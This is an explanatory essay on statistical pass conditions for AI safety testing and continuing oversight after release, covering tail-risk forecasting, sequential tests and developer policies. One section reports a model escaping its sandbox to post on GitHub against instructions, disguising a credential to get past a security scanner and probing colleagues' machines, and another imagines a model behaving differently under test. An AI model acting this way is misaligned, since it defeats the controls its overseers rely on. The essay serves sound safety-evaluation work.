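Comparing the failure rates of two systems takes more prompts than setting a limit on the failure rate of one. If one system fails 1% of the time and another fails 0.5% of the time, a comparison using AdvBench would detect the difference only 23% of the time. Using the largest suite would raise that to 59%, and reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each system.

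Kaur assumed the same failure rates for all the suites, so the audit assessed their size, not their quality. Two of the suites don't test for harmful answers to open-ended requests. XSTest checks whether a system refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions.

A large test can also mislead if its prompts are unlike those in deployment. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the suites were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the suites represent deliberate attacks. But 520 clean answers can't bound the failure rate in deployment without some reason to think the test resembles deployment.

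### Prompts that are not independent

The calculations so far treat each prompt as an independent trial. But test writers often make many prompts from one template, and a system that handles one of them safely will probably handle the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is here the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent ones. The upper bound after a test with no failures would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

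Asking the same prompt several times causes a similar problem. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 describes sampling five responses to each of 328 prompts and finding harmful output for four prompts. Kaur points out that the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts are risky but not how often a user would get a harmful answer. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that failures cluster heavily. In 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, all three responses were safe, while several prompts failed all three times.

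Failures can cluster in deployment too, for example when people share a prompt that gets past a system's safeguards. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. Clustering doesn't affect that product, but it does invalidate the formula for the chance of at least one failure, which assumes failures are independent. Suppose failures average one in 100,000 uses but always come in batches of 100. The chance of any failure in 100,000 uses is then about 1%, compared with 63% if failures were independent, but a failure would come with about 99 others.

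Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, often adapt each prompt to the last answer. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, even if it involves a hundred prompts. One campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, its failure cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 fixed prompts with no unsafe responses, if unsafe systems respond unsafely to 0.1% of prompts and safe ones to 0.05%.

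If the attack would succeed against 90% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones, its failure doesn't help testers tell which kind they have. They therefore need to know how often their attack works on a model known to be unsafe and how often on a safe one. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and almost no laboratory publishes real ones.

### Extrapolating to the worst prompt

A simple count of failures ignores near misses. A prompt that gets a safe answer in a test might get a harmful one once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures that the test didn't produce:

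1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt. If the harmful output is a specific sentence, the model's own word probabilities give p without repeated sampling.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high.
4. For a deployment of n prompts, extend the line to the fraction 1/n and convert the score back into a probability.

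On this line, −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose p is one in a million for the riskiest prompt in 100 and one in 10,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. If we write p as 10^−k, k has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and it falls by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of prompts | Forecast elicitation probability of the worst one |
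|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

Testing each of 1,000 such prompts once would almost certainly produce no failures, although some prompts in a larger deployment would be quite dangerous.

Jones and colleagues forecast the running maximum of the risk per prompt, the fraction of prompts above a chosen risk level, and the aggregate risk, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if each prompt gets one response, where pᵢ is the probability of failure for prompt i. It can be high even if no single prompt is very risky.

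Jones and colleagues tested their method on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. On average it was off by 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores followed a normal distribution, was off by 2.4 powers of ten on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

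The deployments in these tests were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets, far short of billions of uses. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their methods as they learn about a model.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) obtained worse results with real prompts. They used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

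A forecast can be too low if a small test misses one kind of prompt. In another of their experiments, especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set has none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and a line through those scores contains no information about the effective attacks. Jones and colleagues may have avoided this problem because, for each substance, an AI system wrote all the prompts from the same instruction.

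Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this cut the forecast's squared error to about a third. They warn that training a model to improve its risk scores can make those scores a worse measure of safety, so someone should check the model with tests that were not used in training.

Estimating a small elicitation probability takes many samples, but some methods need fewer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making unsafe versions of a model, sampling harmful answers from them and correcting for how much likelier those answers have become. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. Sampling from the original model would take 10 to 20 times as many. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a forum post, claims a larger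 reduction for a related method. A commenter objects that if the altered model strongly favours one insult, the estimate may leave out other insults that the original model would use.

### Forecasting an average rate

Developers may also want to know how often a failure will happen, as well as how bad the worst prompt will be. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying recent conversations with a new model in place of the old one and counting the bad responses. Across several GPT-5 models, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

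Some forecasts were much worse. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 times per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service, and they expect to reduce those differences. Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming they would match the previous model's. It did better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

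OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations, but it would happen about 100 times in a billion real ones.

### Three pass conditions

A pass condition can set a limit on a rate measured once, on the average rate over the deployment window, or on serious failures at any time. Suppose a system fails independently once in 100,000 uses, and people use it a million times:

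| Pass condition | Example | Chance that the system meets it |
|---|---|---|
| A rate measured once | No failures on 520 prompts before release | 99.5% |
| An average rate over the deployment window | At most 20 failures in a million uses | 99.8% |
| No serious failure at any time | No failures in a million uses | 0.005% |

Measuring a failure rate once suits common harms that do little damage each time, such as rude replies or refusals of harmless requests. A few hundred prompts that resemble expected use can show that the rate is low, and a few more failures than expected after release would not be a disaster. The developer should publish the upper bound on the failure rate instead of saying only that the test found no failures.

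An average over the deployment window suits harms that add up, such as small errors in advice or false claims about having checked a source. Developers can forecast the average by replaying conversations, but they have to keep measuring after release to know whether the system meets the condition. A system can also meet a limit on its average despite one very bad day. If it fails 5 times per 100,000 uses on 364 days and 1,000 times per 100,000 on the remaining day, its average for the year is 7.7, assuming equal use each day. It would meet a limit of 10 per 100,000, so the developer may need a daily limit as well.

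The strictest condition suits irreversible harms, such as giving someone workable instructions for a biological weapon. However, no test of realistic size can show that a system will meet it, even if the test finds no failures. To keep the chance of any failure in a million uses below 1%, the failure rate has to be below about one in 100 million, and showing that would take about 300 million trials without a failure. Searching for dangerous prompts doesn't solve the problem either. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly enough to be confident that a system will never behave catastrophically.

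Developers therefore need other evidence for these harms, such as proof that the model lacks the necessary knowledge or that a separate safeguard would stop it. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of the model's dangerous answers. To keep unblocked dangerous answers to one in 100 million uses, the model can then produce one in a million, and showing that takes about 3 million clean trials instead of 300 million. By the rule of three, the 99% figure would be supported if the filter blocked all of 300 dangerous answers in a test. This assumes that the filter works as well on the rare failures in deployment as on the test examples, but attackers will look for answers that it misses.

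## When a pass condition must keep holding after release

A safety test measures one version of a system under conditions the testers chose. After release, the developer may change the system and users may use it differently, so a failure rate that was accurate on the day of the test may be wrong a month later.

### What can change after a pass

Updates are the clearest case. Developers retrain models and make smaller, cheaper copies of them, and sometimes a minor update makes a model much more capable than they expected. OpenAI counts an unexpected increase in capability as grounds for a new assessment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which quotes the policies of twelve developers.

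A model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Someone may connect it to a new tool, find a better way to prompt it or discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past its safeguards. OpenAI therefore treats any single measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what people may later get it to do.

New users can change the failure rate too. Suppose a system fails on one in 100,000 ordinary requests but on one in 100 medical ones. If 1% of requests are medical, it fails about 11 times per 100,000 requests. If a hospital chain signs up and the medical share rises to 10%, the system fails about 101 times per 100,000, even though the model has not changed.

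Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) discusses models that would learn continually, adjusting their weights as people used them. Developers now freeze a model's weights before they evaluate and release it, so conversations with users don't change the weights. The paper's example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that learns whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion.

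CodeBot could pass every test at release and change afterward. It might learn how to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might refuse less often, because users who object to a refusal usually turn out to be legitimate. It might learn to behave more carefully in conversations that resemble a test. And since neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, it could forget some of its safety training. Testing it more often would help only partly, because it would learn from the tests too.

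The initiative suggests a drift bound, a limit on how far the model may move from the version that testers evaluated, with an automatic re-test if it goes further. The comparison has to be with the evaluated version because small changes compound. A failure rate that grows by 5% a week looks almost unchanged from week to week, but after a year it is 12.6 times as high. The initiative also proposes logging what a model learns and keeping its safety behaviour in a part that doesn't learn, but considers none of these ideas fully developed.

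In January 2026, the leading models did not yet use continual learning at scale, and the initiative thought this was still some way off. The initiative treats an evaluation of a frozen model as valid until the next update. That seems too generous, because new tools, prompts or users can make the result out of date sooner.

### What repeated tests do to the error rate

The natural way to check that a condition still holds is to test again, but any one result means less as the number of tests grows. Suppose a safe system has a 5% chance of failing a monthly test by bad luck. Its chance of failing at least once in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A regulator who withdrew every system that failed a monthly test would therefore withdraw nearly half of the safe ones each year. For the same reason, the highest of many noisy polls is too high.

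Retries cause the opposite error. If an unsafe system passes one try in five, and the developer can try ten times and report the best result, the chance of a pass is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Here is how the two systems would do under several rules, assuming independent tries:

| Rule | Safe system (passes 95% of tries) | Unsafe system (passes 20% of tries) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the only try | 95% | 20% |
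| Pass at least one of ten | Almost 100% | 89% |
| Pass all ten | 60% | 0.00001% |
| Pass at least eight of ten | 99% | 0.008% |

The eight-of-ten rule takes as many tries as the best-of-ten rule but separates the two systems far better, because it counts the failures. The tester should therefore set the number of tries in advance and record every one, including any that the developer abandons or blames on a technical fault. If the developer changes the system after a failure, the next test needs new prompts, since the change may have fixed the system's behavior only on the old ones.

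For monthly tests, the simplest correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm equally among the year's twelve tests. Each test then has a false-alarm rate of 0.42%, and the chance of any false alarm in the year stays just under 5%. But lowering the false-alarm rate also makes each test miss more unsafe systems.

A confirmation test is often better. After a failure, the tester runs a second test on new prompts and acts only if the system fails both. This lowers the yearly chance of a false alarm from 46% to 3%. An unsafe system that fails 80% of tests would have a 64% chance of failing both in a given month and an 87% chance of being caught within two months. The second test is also a retry, but it does little harm because the rule allows exactly one and everyone knows that beforehand.

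### A test that never stops

A sequential test keeps a running score of the evidence instead of producing a separate result each month. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the method during the Second World War so that factory inspectors could check fewer items. Suppose a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable and 1 in 100 is not.

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Multiply it by 10 after each failure, because failures are ten times as likely at the higher rate (0.01/0.001).
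3. Multiply it by 0.991 after each safe answer (0.99/0.999).
4. Raise the alarm the first time the score reaches 20.

If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the score's expected next value always equals its current value, like the money of a gambler who makes fair bets. If she starts with $1 and leaves when she has $20, she can succeed at most one time in twenty, because otherwise she would profit on average from fair bets. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the test runs and however often someone checks the score.

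Suppose reviewers check 100 answers a month and find no failures in the first month and one in each of the next three. The month-end scores would be 0.4, 1.7, 6.7 and 27.5, so the alarm would go off in the fourth month. For a system that fails 1 time in 100 from the start, the alarm goes off after about 280 answers on average.

The method is slow to detect a change in a system that starts out safe. After 1,000 safe answers the score is about 0.0001, and detecting a jump to the higher failure rate would then take roughly 900 more answers. Starting a new score each quarter and setting the alarm threshold at 80 instead of 20 mostly solves this. Each quarter then has at most a 1-in-80 chance of a false alarm, so the chance over a year is at most 5%.

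### An audit of a date and an audit of a period

Accountants distinguish between the two kinds of pass condition. SOC 2, a US standard for reports on how service companies protect customers' data, has two types of report. In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the company had suitable controls in place on a stated date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a stated period, often six or twelve months.

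Suppose a company has promised to monitor every session of an AI system but switches the monitor off on one day in ten. An auditor who checks a single random day has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, while one who checks 25 random days has a 7% chance. If the company knows in advance which day the auditor will check, it can leave the monitor on that day and pass.

Current rules for AI developers mix the two types. The table compares when each set of rules requires a new assessment or report. The first row comes from the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. The other rows, except Illinois, come from the texts that METR quotes. For Google DeepMind, that text is version 3.0 of its framework.

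| Rules | On a schedule | After a change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Risk Report every three to six months | When it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
| OpenAI | None among its listed triggers | New frontier models, major changes in how people can use a model, and updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability |
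| Google DeepMind | None among its listed triggers | New versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
| Microsoft | A first check for dangerous capabilities at least every six months | A deeper assessment if that check finds frontier capabilities |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | An updated report every six months on a company's most capable models | When there is good reason to think the case for accepting the risks no longer holds |
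| California's SB 53 | A summary of risks from internal use every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule | New or substantially modified frontier models |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An annual audit from 2028 | |

Triggers adapt to events better than dates do, but they leave more room for argument because the developer usually decides whether a change was "significant" or "meaningful". The Korean company Naver uses both, evaluating every quarter or sooner if performance rises sixfold.

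Anthropic's Risk Reports resemble a Type I report because they describe the company's models and safeguards as of one date, at most 30 days before publication. They also partly resemble a Type II report, since Anthropic must report noteworthy cases where its practice differed from the previous report's description. But Anthropic writes these reports itself. About once a year it also pays an outside reviewer to check whether it followed its main procedures, but that review doesn't focus on whether the results were safe.

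The EU code contains the clearest continuing condition. Companies that sign it agree to keep developing, offering or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. If they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before continuing.

### What happens after a failed re-test

A re-test achieves little if nobody has to act on a bad result. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capabilities needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one with "Critical" capabilities needs them during development too.

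The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic loosened that rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but under the new policy the chief executive and one other officer decide in most cases whether the risks in a report are acceptable.

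Outside evaluators could make such decisions harder to hide. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let them work inside the company, and OpenAI promised something similar. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun this work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

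People who are present all year can gather the kind of evidence that a Type II audit needs, such as whether a safeguard was running in March as well as on the day of the report. However, METR has no access to customer data, so it may learn less about changes in how customers use the models. Anthropic also chose its evaluators, and one of them, SecureBio, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the researchers to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. The comparison holds for access but not for enforcement, because a bank inspector works for an authority that can order the bank to stop, while METR's published terms give it the right to look and report.

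### A model that OpenAI paused and restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a condition the company enforced during use. In spring 2026, OpenAI gave some employees access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and the model did things that pre-deployment tests had missed.

In one case, a model was competing in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and submitted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly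 closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and later record-setting entries used it.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the model after finding a login credential in its code. The model split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together while the program ran. OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was not enough, because steps that looked acceptable on their own could form an unacceptable sequence.

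OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session until the user reviews it. OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be minor. In one of these, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees.

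OpenAI restored limited access and several weeks later had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. OpenAI's account is good evidence that tests before deployment can miss important failures, because it had little reason to invent them. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker, because OpenAI gives no counts, the replays covered only a small set of situations, and the model didn't always try the same thing again. OpenAI also designed and tested the safeguards itself and decided when to restore access.

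In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools at the time, and it widened its monitoring afterwards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a stopping rule for likely breaches of a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An unclear case therefore ends in a pause, whereas the model could keep running while the teams argued if they had to prove that the alarm was real.

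By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. OpenAI also said it monitored its frontier models in most settings, including all internal uses with tools. It had therefore combined a series of reviews with a condition that continues to apply between them.

### Is one gate enough?

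A single gate is easy to understand and costs money only once. It is also hard to postpone, because the developer can't release the system until the test is over. A re-test is easier to postpone, because the system is already in use. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy's version history that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed work that might underestimate what a model could do. The delay probably did no harm, and the longer interval may have led to better tests, but customers could keep using the existing models in the meantime.

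Continuing checks also take more resources. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Stopping a system becomes harder once people rely on it, because a pause may then shut down a customer's business rather than just delay a launch.

The main argument for a continuing condition is that many failures can happen between tests. Suppose an update causes 100 failures a day. If the developer re-tests every six months, the next test is on average three months away, and about 9,000 failures will happen first. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a problem, and its teams then have another 30 minutes to decide what to do. If the monitoring detected the problem immediately and OpenAI met both limits, about four failures would happen before the teams decided.

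Those four could still be too many. Other people copied the GitHub submission's method even though it was public only briefly. Irreversible harms require a strict gate even with excellent monitoring. For harms that build up slowly, a developer could reasonably accept a simpler gate and do more checking afterwards. Later checks are needed in both cases, because OpenAI's model failed in ways nobody had yet written a test for.

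### A template for a combined rule

The wording below is for an imaginary AI agent that answers customers' questions and can use a few tools. The numbers are examples.

| Part | Example wording |
|---|---|
| What the pass covers | "This pass applies to version 4.2, with the tools and user groups listed in the annex." |
| Gate | "Before release, the evaluator runs ten sets of 500 new prompts. The system passes a set if it fails on at most two prompts, and it must pass at least eight sets. The evaluator publishes all ten results." |
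| Running check | "Each week, reviewers check 100 randomly chosen answers and update the sequential score. They start a new score each quarter and raise the alarm if it reaches 80." |
| Serious failures | "Any sign of a serious failure raises the alarm at once, whatever the score." |
| Re-test | "The system must pass the gate again before the company changes its weights, adds a tool or admits a new group of users. It must also pass within 14 days of a new jailbreak becoming public, and at least every six months." |
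| Missed deadline | "If a re-test is late, the company suspends the system until the test is complete." |
| Stopping | "If the duty officer can't show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, she suspends the affected feature. She needs nobody's approval." |
| Restarting | "The system must pass the gate on new prompts and a test based on the failure. For the first 30 days, only a tenth of users have access. The safety board, not the product team, makes the decision." |
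| Audit | "Every year, an outside auditor reports on the whole period, including every test attempt, alarm, suspension and missed deadline." |

A system that fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 would almost always pass this gate, and one that fails on 1 in 100 almost never would. If the failure rate rose to 1 in 100 at the start of a quarter, the weekly check would raise the alarm after about four weeks on average. A company that needs to know sooner has to review more answers each week.

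The clauses on stopping and restarting work only if the company can switch the system off. If it publishes the weights, other people can run their own copies and remove the safeguards, and no duty officer can suspend those copies. The gate for such a release should therefore be much stricter, and the evaluator should test the model without its safeguards and with the best tools that users are likely to build for it.
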